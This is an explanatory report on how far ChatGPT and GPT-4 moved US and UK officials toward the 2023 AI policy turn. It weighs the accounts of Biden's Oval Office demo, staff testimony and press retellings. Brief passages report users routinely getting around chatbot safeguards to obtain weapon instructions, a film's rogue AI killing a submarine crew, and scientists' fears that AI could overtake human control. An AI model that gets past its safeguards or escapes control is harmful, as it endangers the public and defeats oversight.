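# What US and UK officials said about ChatGPT and GPT-4 as reasons for their 2023 turn to AI risk

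## What changed in 2023, and what would it mean for a chatbot to have caused it?

In 2023, the US president and the UK prime minister took up the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), which specialist offices had previously handled. By early November, President Joe Biden had issued an executive order on AI, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government had hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. This report calls that shift, from early in the year to the summit, the 2023 turn. Several officials involved, or aides speaking for them, partly credited a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. The officials had used one or watched one work, and it had affected how they thought about AI.

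Both governments had AI policies before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Seger (2024), in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*, traced British policy from the Industrial Strategy of 2017, which made AI the first of four "Grand Challenges", to the National AI Strategy of September 2021. The White House published a 73-page Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. People who had advised the White House told Diamond, for the June 2023 CNN article *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, that the blueprint was an important foundation but that they had worried the administration was paying AI too little attention. The change to explain in 2023 is therefore that both governments gave AI a higher priority and moved faster on it.

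### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Sam Altman, chief executive of the American company OpenAI, posted about its new chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, in a message that appears in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Anyone with an OpenAI account could use it free. OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview and warned that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". GPT-4, which followed on 14 March 2023, was a new model (the trained system that produces the text) and not a separate chatbot. Users reached it through ChatGPT but needed a paid subscription, as Capelouto (2023) reported that day in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, says that the difference between the new model and the older one, GPT-3.5, "can be subtle" in ordinary conversation but is clearer on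 harder tasks. For example, on a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

GPT-3.5 had finished training early in 2022, so much of what was new when ChatGPT launched that November was access. People with no technical training could now type a question into a free web page and get an answer. An official who "saw ChatGPT" after mid-March 2023 may have seen either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and a request for a poem or a summary might not have revealed which.

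### The order of events

In early April 2023, Biden told his science advisers that they would discuss the opportunities and risks of AI (Biden, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, 2023). When a reporter asked him whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. It could be." He did not mention ChatGPT in these remarks. The council then met with him privately (Ambrose, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, 2023), so his public remarks are weak evidence of what they discussed there.

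A month later, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials met Altman and the chief executives of Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden "dropped by", according to the readout the White House (2023) published that day. Within two weeks, Altman testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the full record of that hearing.

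In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments, which included testing the security of their models before release. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy group EPIC, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House published the official fact sheet as *Biden-Harris administration secures voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). Biden's order came at the end of October, and its text is in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

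In Britain, ministers had put a white paper (a formal statement of policy) before Parliament in March, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Sunak met company heads in May, and the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) contains the joint statement. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) summarizes the summit's main outcomes.

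One event on the list came from an American non-profit rather than either government. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Altman, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed a one-sentence statement. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

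| Date | Event | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The Decoder |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Capelouto |
| 29 March 2023 | UK ministers present the AI white paper to Parliament | UK government |
| 4 April 2023 | Biden speaks to his science advisers about AI | Biden |
| 4 May 2023 | Harris and other officials meet four AI chief executives at the White House | White House |
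| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies to a Senate subcommittee | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the Downing Street meeting) | UK government |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | Center for AI Safety |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | White House |
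| 30 October 2023 | Biden issues Executive Order 14110 | Federal Register |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park | UK government |

The white paper came out only fifteen days after GPT-4, so officials had probably written most of it before they could have used that model. Four of the events that followed fell within 27 days in May. An official who explained in June what had changed his mind could have been drawing on ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, conversations with company heads, a televised hearing and a public warning from famous scientists. It would be hard for him to remember how much each had influenced him.

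Journalists also have trouble with the chronology. Diamond put the industry's warnings of "the risk of extinction from AI" some weeks before an Oval Office meeting in early April, but the words he quoted match the statement of 30 May. It's a small slip, or perhaps only a compressed sentence, but it reverses the order of the warning and the president's reaction.

### Who is speaking, and when

The evidence about what moved officials comes in three forms, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

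A first-person statement is an official's own words about what he or she saw, used or felt. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May hearing, opened it with remarks that ChatGPT had written for him and called the chatbot's apparent reasoning "pretty impressive". He certainly said it, and he was plainly talking about a chatbot. Many statements from that year are less useful as evidence about ChatGPT because the official is talking about AI in general. Biden told reporters in June that the technological change was "staggering", but reading that as a statement about ChatGPT requires a further inference. Officials speaking in public may also mention a chatbot because their listeners have heard of it.

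An aide's account, in which a staff member tells a journalist how a leader reacted, can describe private reactions that no transcript records. In the best-known one, Biden was "wowed" by ChatGPT when it was demonstrated to him in the Oval Office. Diamond, who reported this, didn't name the source of the word "wowed". Readers often can't tell who supplied the details in such accounts, and the people who pass them on have an interest in showing a president who is engaged and up to date.

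Later accounts are interviews, memoirs, books and articles that explain, after the events, what motivated an official. People out of office can be franker, but they also know how things turned out. By then, the idea that ChatGPT had alerted everyone to AI risk had become the standard story of 2023, and people could easily fit their own memories to it.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the White House science office, told Diamond that ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear" and that Congress and the White House then "went into high gear". He knew the office and the people, but he had left in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so on this point he is an informed observer rather than a participant.

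### Four things a chatbot could have done

A chatbot caused part of the turn if, without it, that part would have come later, taken a different form, or not happened at all. It could have influenced officials directly, when they used it themselves, or indirectly, through voters, reporters and company lobbyists who had used it and then raised the subject. Either way, it could have had at least four different effects.

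The weakest is awareness, where an official learns that such systems exist and roughly what they can do. Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, said that a year earlier "we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". This is good evidence of awareness, particularly by the indirect route, because Hawley was describing the public. The remark doesn't show whether he had used a chatbot himself.

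Urgency is the sense that action has to come soon, and a person can know all about a technology without feeling it. The British white paper, for example, discussed chatbots and large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) but still warned against "rushing to legislate too early". Urgency can also come from something other than the chatbot. Biden in April and Blumenthal in May both brought up social media as a case where harm had come before safeguards, and Diamond found the same regret among officials in general. Officials who remembered that might hurry to act on any new technology that spread fast, whatever they thought of its answers. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, was describing urgency when she said that people were "moving faster than they normally do", but her remark doesn't show whether the chatbot or the memory of social media had produced it.

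Calendars are better evidence than feelings that a subject has risen on an institution's agenda. The guest list of 4 May is strong evidence that AI had: the president's chief of staff, national security adviser, domestic policy adviser and chief economic adviser all attended. So is Diamond's report that senior officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week that spring. But a crowded schedule is poor evidence that the president was astonished by AI, because staff or reporters can push a subject up the agenda while the leader stays unmoved. A leader can also be delighted by a technology and soon forget it, so a president's astonishment is poor evidence about his priorities unless the schedule changes afterwards.

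Another possible effect is belief in a particular danger, which readers most often confuse with the other effects. Blumenthal's questioning of Altman shows that they can occur separately. The senator was aware of ChatGPT, impressed by it, and felt enough urgency to promise a series of hearings. He then read out a line he attributed to Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to the "continued existence of humanity", and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Jobs were his own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered at length about employment, and it was another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. A historian who knew only that Blumenthal had praised ChatGPT and quoted a sentence about the end of humanity might well have counted him among those worried about extinction.

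Blumenthal had interpreted a sentence about existential risk, which here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, as being about the labour market. Harris (2023), in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, spoke of threats to security, civil rights, privacy and faith in democracy. The readout of that meeting added jobs, while the British statement after the Downing Street meeting twenty days later included "existential threats". The same chatbot was available in both capitals, so if contact with it had been enough to tell officials what to fear, their lists should have been more alike. This suggests that officials drew their lists of dangers at least partly from other sources, though the comparison is imperfect because a joint statement records what people discussed, not what a prime minister believed.

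For the Bletchley summit, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as quoted by Seger. The boundary moves as models improve, and the word "exceed" covers systems that nobody had yet used. An official who feared what those systems might do had to believe that the models would keep getting better and that some specific misuse or failure would follow. A chatbot that writes good verse might make the first belief easier to hold, but it has very little bearing on the second, for which he would need an argument and probably a person to make it. The strongest evidence that a chatbot contributed to such a belief would be an official who had heard the argument before, had dismissed it, and took it seriously only after using a chatbot.

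## What was Biden shown, and what did it do to him?

Almost everything known about Biden's encounter with ChatGPT comes from other people. Diamond reported it first, in an article that The American Presidency Project lists under 20 June 2023. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, later gave the Associated Press a less precise description of what Biden had seen, which also included a Tom Cruise film. Nearly a year after Diamond's article, Arati Prabhakar, the science adviser who brought the laptop, described the session to the journalist Steven Levy. WIRED (2024) printed Levy's interview in its July–August issue, and the newsletter Ben's Bites has the full text.

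### The Oval Office demonstration

The session was a demonstration that staff staged for President Biden. They chose what he would see and built the session around one of his jokes. On 21 March 2023, he gave the National Medal of Arts to Bruce Springsteen, a singer from New Jersey. According to the transcript, Biden's *Remarks on Presenting the National Medal of Arts* (2023), he told Springsteen about a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware, Biden's home state. He said Delaware had won the river right up to the New Jersey bank, so for all he knew he could claim Springsteen too.

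Prabhakar told Levy that she had never heard of the case but that she and her colleagues thought it would be fun to use. They first asked ChatGPT to explain it to a first grader, and the answer began with "OK, kiddo" and compared the case to having a fight with someone. They then asked for a Supreme Court brief and got a formal legal analysis, followed by a song about the case in Springsteen's style. They also made pictures, including one of Biden's dog, Commander, sitting behind the president's desk. Prabhakar remembered Biden saying, "Wow, I can't believe it could do that."

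ChatGPT produced only text that spring, so the staff must have used a different program for the picture of the dog. Neither Prabhakar nor Diamond said whether the chatbot was running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but either model could probably have managed these requests, since a published court ruling and a famous songwriter's style are easy material for a model trained on huge amounts of text. Neither account mentions anyone checking the brief against the real case. Biden saw that a machine could write quickly and in any voice he liked, but the session didn't test whether it was accurate or whether it could help someone do serious harm.

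Prabhakar also used the session to explain how the technology works. She said that it "seems like a crazy magical thing" but that one has to look under the hood at the computer systems, which people train on data and then use to make statistical predictions. If Biden took this in, he might have come away impressed but a little less mystified.

In Diamond's shorter version, an aide types a single request, to summarize the ruling and turn it into a Springsteen song. Diamond doesn't mention the first grader, the legal brief or the dog. He reported that several top advisers attended, including Reed, Prabhakar and the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and that the meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs. None of this contradicts Prabhakar, since Diamond may have chosen only the most vivid example. Prabhakar spoke of chatbot "demonstrations", so there may have been more than one session, but the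 Springsteen song appears in both accounts and it's simplest to assume that they describe the same meeting.

Diamond and Levy disagree about the date. Diamond put the demonstration in early April and Levy put it in March, though the month appears in Levy's introduction and not in anything he quotes Prabhakar as saying. The demonstration must have come after the medal ceremony, because the prompts drew on a joke Biden made there. He spoke at 4:50 p.m. on 21 March, so a March demonstration would have taken place that evening or in the ten days after it. Prabhakar's recollection that he "had just been" at the ceremony suggests a short gap, while Diamond wrote that the joke came "weeks earlier". Diamond was writing less than three months after the demonstration and Levy more than a year after it. Levy was also imprecise about the executive order, which he put six months after the demonstration,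 although late March to 30 October is about seven. Early April seems more likely, but the last days of March remain possible.

A difference of a week or two in the demonstration's date matters mainly because the possible dates fall on either side of 4 April, when Biden met his science advisers and told a reporter that AI "could be" dangerous. If the demonstration came in March, he gave that guarded answer after he had been amazed, and his amazement had not turned into alarm. If it came later in April, the answer shows what he thought beforehand. In the same remarks he said that companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. A month later he dropped by the meeting with the AI chief executives to make the same point, according to the official account, Biden's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023). So if the demonstration came later in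 April, his main public demand of the companies was the same before and after it.

### What changed afterwards

Diamond wrote that by the end of the meeting Biden had "reminded" his aides that AI should be a top priority, which had already been clear in the West Wing "for weeks". People who repeat the story tend to leave this out. If Diamond is right, the demonstration can't be what put AI on the White House agenda. Busy staff don't prepare a demonstration for the president on a subject they consider minor, so this one was partly a result of their interest in AI, whatever effect it then had on Biden's. Levy also wrote that Prabhakar had already been educating senior officials about the technology.

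The subject was not new to Biden either. His administration already had its AI Bill of Rights blueprint, and in February he had signed an order that, among other things, told federal agencies to root out bias in the AI they used. Prabhakar said that this "wasn't the first time he was aware of AI" and that the demonstration gave him direct experience of it. He already knew that AI existed and carried risks, but he may have lacked a feel for what the new systems could do.

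Her best evidence concerns urgency. When Levy asked which issues had engaged the president most after he saw the demo, she didn't pick one, but said that "the main thing that changed in that period was his sense of urgency". She was in a position to know, since she was in the room and worked on the subject with him for months afterwards. But "that period" could also cover the news coverage, the briefings, the meetings with company heads and the talk in Congress, and she didn't try to separate their effects from the demo's. Her answer is good evidence that Biden came to see AI as more urgent in the spring of 2023, but only suggestive evidence that the demo was the reason.

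Stronger evidence would be an order Biden gave soon after the demonstration for something his staff had not already been planning, but the public accounts don't describe one. Diamond dated the start of the senior officials' frequent meetings on AI only to "earlier this spring", which could mean before or after the demonstration.

There is even less evidence that the chatbot made Biden fear a catastrophe. Prabhakar said Biden had asked his staff to manage the risks so that the country could get the benefits. The risks she listed were deception and fraud, safety and security, civil rights, privacy, and harm to workers and intellectual property. Only Levy mentioned human extinction, in his introduction, and he attributed the idea to "some". "Safety and security" could include very serious dangers, but Prabhakar didn't say that the chatbot had made Biden think of them.

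The session took on a larger role as others retold the story. Levy wrote that "this all happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world", a claim about the reaction of the public, and through it the government, that doesn't depend on the Oval Office session. When Varanasi (2024), in *Biden used ChatGPT for the first time*, summarized the interview for Business Insider, the session became Biden's "first encounter with generative AI" (AI that produces text, images or sound), which "sparked concern" and was followed by "sweeping legislation". Prabhakar had not said that the demonstration sparked the concern. The "legislation" was an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to the government; only Congress can pass legislation. Varanasi also credited ChatGPT with the picture of the dog. These changes are small, but together they make a session that gave Biden some direct experience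 seem like the origin of a law.

### Did Biden use ChatGPT himself?

On 4 May, the day the four chief executives came to the White House, several outlets reported that Biden had tried ChatGPT himself as well as watching an aide use it. Axios' *Biden races to come up with AI plan* (2023) reported that he had experimented with ChatGPT and found it fascinating, but gave no source beyond the phrase "Axios has learned". An unnamed White House official told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the president had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT" and had "experimented with it".

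The statement on the record was narrower. At that day's press briefing, a reporter asked about Biden's views on AI and what he had asked ChatGPT. According to Rev's transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Jean-Pierre acknowledged that there had been questions about whether he had used the chatbot, then said, "Yes, the President has been extensively briefed on ChatGPT, and knows how it works." The "yes" seems to answer a different question from the rest of the sentence. PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress* (2023) also quoted her saying that he had been briefed and knew how it works. She said she hadn't asked him what he thought of it.

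Biden may have tried ChatGPT on his own without anyone recording it. Or "experimented with it" may have been a staff member's description of the Oval Office session, where the president was present while other people entered the prompts. Nobody has published a question that he typed himself. A named witness has said that he saw ChatGPT working, but the claim that he used it rests on an anonymous official, an unsourced line in Axios and an ambiguous "yes".

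### What Biden said in public, April to June

All the reports of Biden's amazement at the chatbot are secondhand. Prabhakar quoted his "Wow" from memory, "wowed" is Diamond's word, and "fascinated" is from Axios. The reports are hardly independent, since their details very probably all came from the White House. Biden spoke publicly about AI several times that spring, and his remarks give some idea of how his thinking developed, but they contain very little about chatbots.

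His language did get stronger. On 4 April he had said only that AI might turn out to be dangerous. On 4 May, in a video he posted to Twitter, he told the chief executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" and that he hoped they could "educate us" about what was needed to protect society (Euronews, 2023). In the text he posted with the video, he called AI one of the most powerful tools of the age and said that enjoying its benefits depended on reducing its risks (Smithsonian Magazine, *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks*, 2023).

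The different settings could explain why Biden's statements in April and May differed, so the difference doesn't show that he saw the demonstration in between or that it changed his mind. In April he was answering a question that a reporter called out at the end of his remarks. In May he was speaking on camera to the people who made the technology, and had good reason to sound serious.

Biden came closest to talking about AI outgrowing human control on 1 June, in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023). In a passage the Washington Examiner quoted, he told the graduates that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office (he first said twelve, then corrected himself) and that some were "very worried that A.I. can actually overtake human thinking and planning". Unless he misremembered the room, he can't have meant the meeting of 4 April, which took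 place in the State Dining Room.

Biden was passing on the scientists' worry, and didn't say whether he shared it beyond adding that "we've got a lot to deal with". He attributed the idea to them rather than to a chatbot. The subject was also in the news, since the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI two days before the speech.

A week later, Biden held a news conference with Sunak at the White House. His prepared opening, recorded in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), briefly mentions AI, alongside semiconductors and quantum computing, as a technology that the two countries should develop safely. He made the "staggering" remark later, while answering questions. In the fuller version quoted by The Jerusalem Post, he doubted that human history had ever seen so fundamental a potential change in technology.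 Navy Times' *Biden and Sunak to focus on Ukraine, economy* (2023) also quotes him describing a "limitless capacity and possibility" that had to be handled "with great care". He sounded as much excited as afraid, and this unscripted answer is probably closer to how he felt than his prepared opening.

On 20 June Biden met researchers and other experts from outside the big companies in San Francisco. Before the press left, he predicted more technological change in the next ten years than in the last fifty and told the group, "I have a lot to learn" (*Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He mentioned search engines, driving directions, disease and climate change, but not ChatGPT, even though Diamond's article about the Springsteen song came out that same day.

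### Fake voices and bad poetry

*Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), appeared on the morning Biden was to sign the executive order. In it, Reed said the president had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". He said Biden had seen fake images of himself and of his dog, had seen how AI "can make bad poetry", and had come across voice cloning, in which a program copies a person's voice from a few seconds of recording and can make it say anything.

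The dog is almost certainly Commander at the desk, and the bad poetry may well be the Springsteen song. If so, Reed was partly describing the demonstration that Prabhakar described to Levy the following year. His account then supports hers on the picture, which Diamond's account lacks, though he thought less of the verse than she did. Neither account of the Oval Office session mentions the fake images of Biden or the cloned voices, so staff presumably showed him these on other days. The "alarmed" half of Reed's description fits the voices much better than the poetry, since Reed called voice cloning "incredible and terrifying" and said nothing comparable about a chatbot.

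Biden confirmed this part himself that afternoon. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he explained that fraudsters could imitate someone from a three-second recording, mentioned having watched a fake of himself, and said that his reaction had been, "When the hell did I say that?" When the audience laughed, he told them he was serious and called the technology "mind-blowing". The three-second detail also appears in Reed's interview, so it probably came from the White House's prepared material, but the reaction sounds like Biden's own. This is his clearest public description that year of something an AI system had made and how it struck him.

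Hearing a fake of himself also has a plausible connection to policy, which the chatbot demonstration lacks. Boak and O'Brien reported that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to give priority to labelling and watermarking (marking a file to show that a machine made it), and that he wanted to stop scammers from phoning older people in a relative's voice. In his speech, he went straight from the fake of himself to those scams, and then to the labelling standards that the order called for. Introducing him at the ceremony, Harris said that deep fakes (realistic fabricated recordings and images) were among the threats the administration considered when it drew up the 2022 blueprint. The administration was therefore worried about deep fakes before Biden heard one of himself, though hearing it may have led him to give them higher priority.

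By October he also had much more than demonstrations to draw on. According to Boak and O'Brien, his science advisers had focused on AI at two meetings and his cabinet had discussed it at two more. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist had told him how AI might help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist had shown him how it could model extreme floods. On the Thursday before he signed the order, he met with his aides to finalize it, and the meeting lasted 70 minutes instead of the planned 30. All this attention makes it harder to tell how much any one experience influenced him.

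### The film at Camp David

Reed also told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David, the president's country retreat. The villain is a rogue AI called "the Entity", which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. "If he hadn't already been concerned" about AI before the film, Reed said, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about".

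Reed was half joking. He described Biden as already concerned, as the word "more" confirms, and said the film gave him more to worry about. He did not say that the film had changed Biden's mind or had anything to do with the order.

Two days after Fortune carried the Associated Press report, it published its own article, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023). The factor was the film, which the article said had "helped inspire" the president to sign. That same week, The A.V. Club published *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible* (2023). Both headlines go beyond what Reed said, but the articles are more careful further down. Hagy and Jones noted that the order had been months in the making, that Biden was impressed and alarmed before he saw the film, and that nobody knew exactly when he had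 seen it. The A.V. Club's writer conceded that it "wasn't exclusively the movie".

The film can't be why Biden started taking AI seriously. Hagy and Jones gave its premiere as 12 July 2023. By then Biden had told the chief executives about "enormous danger", called the technology "staggering" and held his meeting in San Francisco. The order was also under way, as Diamond had reported on 20 June that officials were preparing executive orders on AI for that summer. A president can sometimes get hold of a film before the public does, but Biden would have needed it months early for it to explain what his staff were doing in the spring.

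The film may still have had a modest effect on Biden, though it would be hard to detect. He saw it in the summer, and the order wasn't final until late October. Being frightened by the film could have made him more willing to spend time on the order, or more receptive to warnings about systems that escape control. But neither Reed nor the reporters who repeated his story named a provision that Biden added or strengthened after watching it. When Biden signed the order, he talked about the telephone scams and didn't mention the film's submarine.

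## What did White House staff say had made AI urgent, and do later accounts agree?

Biden said little in public about why AI had become urgent. His staff and advisers said more, and Diamond collected much of it for his CNN article in June 2023. He quoted the White House chief of staff and science adviser, who talked about speed, and an unnamed outside adviser and a former official, who talked about ChatGPT.

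Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, told Diamond that the government couldn't take years to understand or regulate AI. "You've got to measure time in weeks," he said. He warned that if officials moved too slowly, the technology would have "leapfrogged" their rules. His argument would apply to any technology that changed as quickly, whether or not it was dangerous. In the remarks Diamond quoted, Zients said he wanted to minimize "unintended consequences", but he didn't name a more specific danger or mention a chatbot.

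Prabhakar told Diamond that AI was "a matter of great urgency". In an August 2023 interview with the Associated Press, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, she wouldn't give a date for the next measures, saying only that they would come "fast" and that this came "directly from the top". Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI in 2023, said much the same on The Ezra Klein Show in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He said his job existed because Biden had insisted, in public and in private, that "we cannot move at the typical government pace".

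Prabhakar and Buchanan traced the urgency to Biden, but staff often credit the president. Prabhakar also said that Biden's sense of urgency grew after his staff showed him ChatGPT, and Diamond reported that the staff had treated AI as a top priority for weeks before that. Biden and his staff can't have got all their urgency from each other, so some of it probably came from outside the White House.

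The outside adviser in Diamond's article was a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, an expert panel that advises the president. The member said the same conversation would have gone very differently six months earlier, and described a "wake-up call" inside the federal government. Six months before June 2023, ChatGPT was only a few weeks old, so the timing is consistent with ChatGPT having prompted the change. But Diamond made the link to ChatGPT in his own words, and he didn't report what the member had seen officials do differently.

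The former official was Venkatasubramanian, who had left the White House before ChatGPT came out. He said that people who followed AI closely already had these concerns, and that ChatGPT served to "democratize the fear" by spreading them to the general public. By his account, officials were responding to the public's reaction at least as much as to anything they had seen a chatbot do.

He probably wasn't talking about fear of extinction, either. He had co-written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. That October, in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), he called the focus on cataclysmic AI risk "speculative science fiction" and worried that it would distract Congress from the harm existing systems were doing.

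Alondra Nelson, who ran the science office before Prabhakar, also described ChatGPT as a spur to action. In *Biden's legacy on AI policy*, a December 2024 NPR report, Shivaram paraphrased her as saying that after ChatGPT came out, the administration was under pressure and moved fast. Shivaram didn't say who Nelson thought had applied the pressure. Prabhakar had taken over the office by the spring of 2023, so Nelson wasn't running it during most of the period she described. She had also overseen early work on the blueprint, so she had some reason to think well of the administration's record.

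The best statement from someone in office throughout is Prabhakar's, from June 2024. She told Hendrix (2024), in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, that AI had already been in people's lives but that chatbots and image generators had put it "right smack in front of us". AI then became a very significant priority for Biden and Harris. Prabhakar was promoting a conference about other uses of AI, such as weather forecasting and new materials, and she agreed with Hendrix that she didn't want people to treat chatbots and image generators as the whole of AI. So she had no obvious reason that day to exaggerate the effect of chatbots.

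### Zients, social media and earlier work

Several people familiar with the White House's work told Diamond that another reason was Zients himself. He knew the technology industry well and became chief of staff in February 2023, just as ChatGPT was taking off. One senior official called him an "accelerator" of the work on AI.

His office steered the senior officials' frequent meetings on AI, and the subject came up regularly at the Saturday strategy meetings of Biden's closest advisers. Buchanan's later recollections support this. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said he had moved to a job working with the chief of staff's office, where he had more control. He estimated that the government hired more than a thousand people across its agencies in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI capacity.

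Zients's influence on the pace therefore seems real, but it's hard to separate from ChatGPT's because the two arrived at almost the same time. If reporters, members of Congress and company heads hadn't all been talking about the chatbot, a new chief of staff with his background might still have pushed AI up the agenda, or he might have spent his first months on something else. The official who used the word "accelerator" seems to have thought the work was already moving when Zients arrived.

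Diamond also reported the officials' regret over social media, which continued after 2023. At Prabhakar's conference in June 2024, Education Secretary Miguel Cardona wondered aloud what early safeguards on social media might have done for young people's mental health. Hendrix noted that several other speakers made the same comparison.

Regret over social media can't explain the timing by itself, because people had been worrying about social media for years. ChatGPT may well have made officials think the same thing was about to happen with AI, since it reached the public quickly and before the government had rules for it.

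White House officials also stressed that they were building on earlier work. They had the blueprint, and earlier in 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had published a framework for managing AI risks. The administration had also announced $140 million for new AI research institutes. This work helps explain how the White House could act quickly once it decided to, but it does much less to explain that decision. Some of the earlier work had also been slow. Diamond called the guidance that federal agencies were expecting on how to buy and use AI "long-awaited".

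### The staff who took AI seriously before ChatGPT

Interviews are the most useful later evidence about the staff's motives. Harris's 2025 memoir, *107 Days*, is about her 2024 presidential campaign. The journalists Karen Hao, Keach Hagey and Parmy Olson have written books about OpenAI and its rivals, but mainly about the companies and the people who run them.

Buchanan gave ChinaTalk the most detailed account, and it begins well before ChatGPT. He said he became convinced of AI's importance between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out scaling laws. These laws describe how a model's errors fall at a roughly predictable rate as developers use more computing power to train it.

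Buchanan pointed to a 2020 paper, by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, that gave this idea a mathematical basis. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that May, gave him further evidence that large investments in computing power would pay off. He said the two together convinced him and others who were about to join the Biden administration.

If AI progress depended on computing power, the United States could slow China's progress by limiting its supply of advanced chips. Buchanan and a few colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 working towards such limits, and the first of the new export controls came in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released. Buchanan gave much of the credit to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who listened to them while the administration was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

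In September 2022, Sullivan gave a speech about keeping as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as an effort to stay several generations ahead of China, especially in semiconductors and AI.

Buchanan told this story after AI had improved much as he expected, so he may remember having been more certain than he was. But in the summer of 2020 he argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. That article is good evidence that he held the view before he entered the White House.

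His account is also compatible with the claim that ChatGPT changed the White House's priorities. He said few people cared about AI when his group started, and he was proud that they had acted "before the whole world woke up". He recalled that in 2023 "we were looking for things" to do on AI, and that he pushed for a competition to test how well AI could find security flaws in software. His group had come into office with a plan for chips, so the search for new ideas in 2023 suggests that others in government now wanted action on AI too.

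Buchanan also said that a 2023 New York Times article by Kevin Roose had brought AI to a new set of non-technical people. He was probably thinking of Roose's February account of a long and unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, rather than with ChatGPT. If so, any officials among those readers learned about chatbots from someone else's conversation with one.

The chip controls are weaker evidence of concern about AI safety. Buchanan said that the administration justified them by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking before it considered very powerful AI. The controls show that some staff thought AI would be a source of national power, but a person could believe that and still give little thought to whether the systems were safe or whether companies should test them before release.

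The administration took its first big action on AI and chips before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have caused it. Without the public interest that followed ChatGPT, though, it's doubtful that the White House would have moved as fast on the voluntary commitments and executive order of 2023. Buchanan's group could supply expertise for those measures, but he himself described how little attention AI received in 2021 and 2022.

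### What the staff thought could go wrong

Most of the dangers Prabhakar described in her August 2023 interview were ones that existing systems already posed. Her first example was that people "routinely" got around chatbots' safeguards and could get them to explain how to build a weapon. Safeguards were probably on her mind because hackers were soon to test AI systems at an event the White House had helped to organize. She also said that facial recognition had led to wrongful arrests of Black people, and that companies could learn a great deal about someone by combining scattered pieces of personal data.

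White House officials rarely connected a chatbot to a danger that might be very serious, as this one did. She didn't say what kind of weapon she meant, or that seeing a chatbot give such instructions had changed her view of AI. A chatbot that can repeat dangerous instructions is also a different problem from an AI system that escapes human control.

Prabhakar compared AI to medicine to explain what the government should do. Before clinical trials, she said, someone could sell a powder that might cure a person or kill them. Trials don't reveal exactly how a drug will act on every cell in the body, but they can show it is safe enough to use. She thought AI needed something similar, because even its developers can't fully explain how their models reach an answer.

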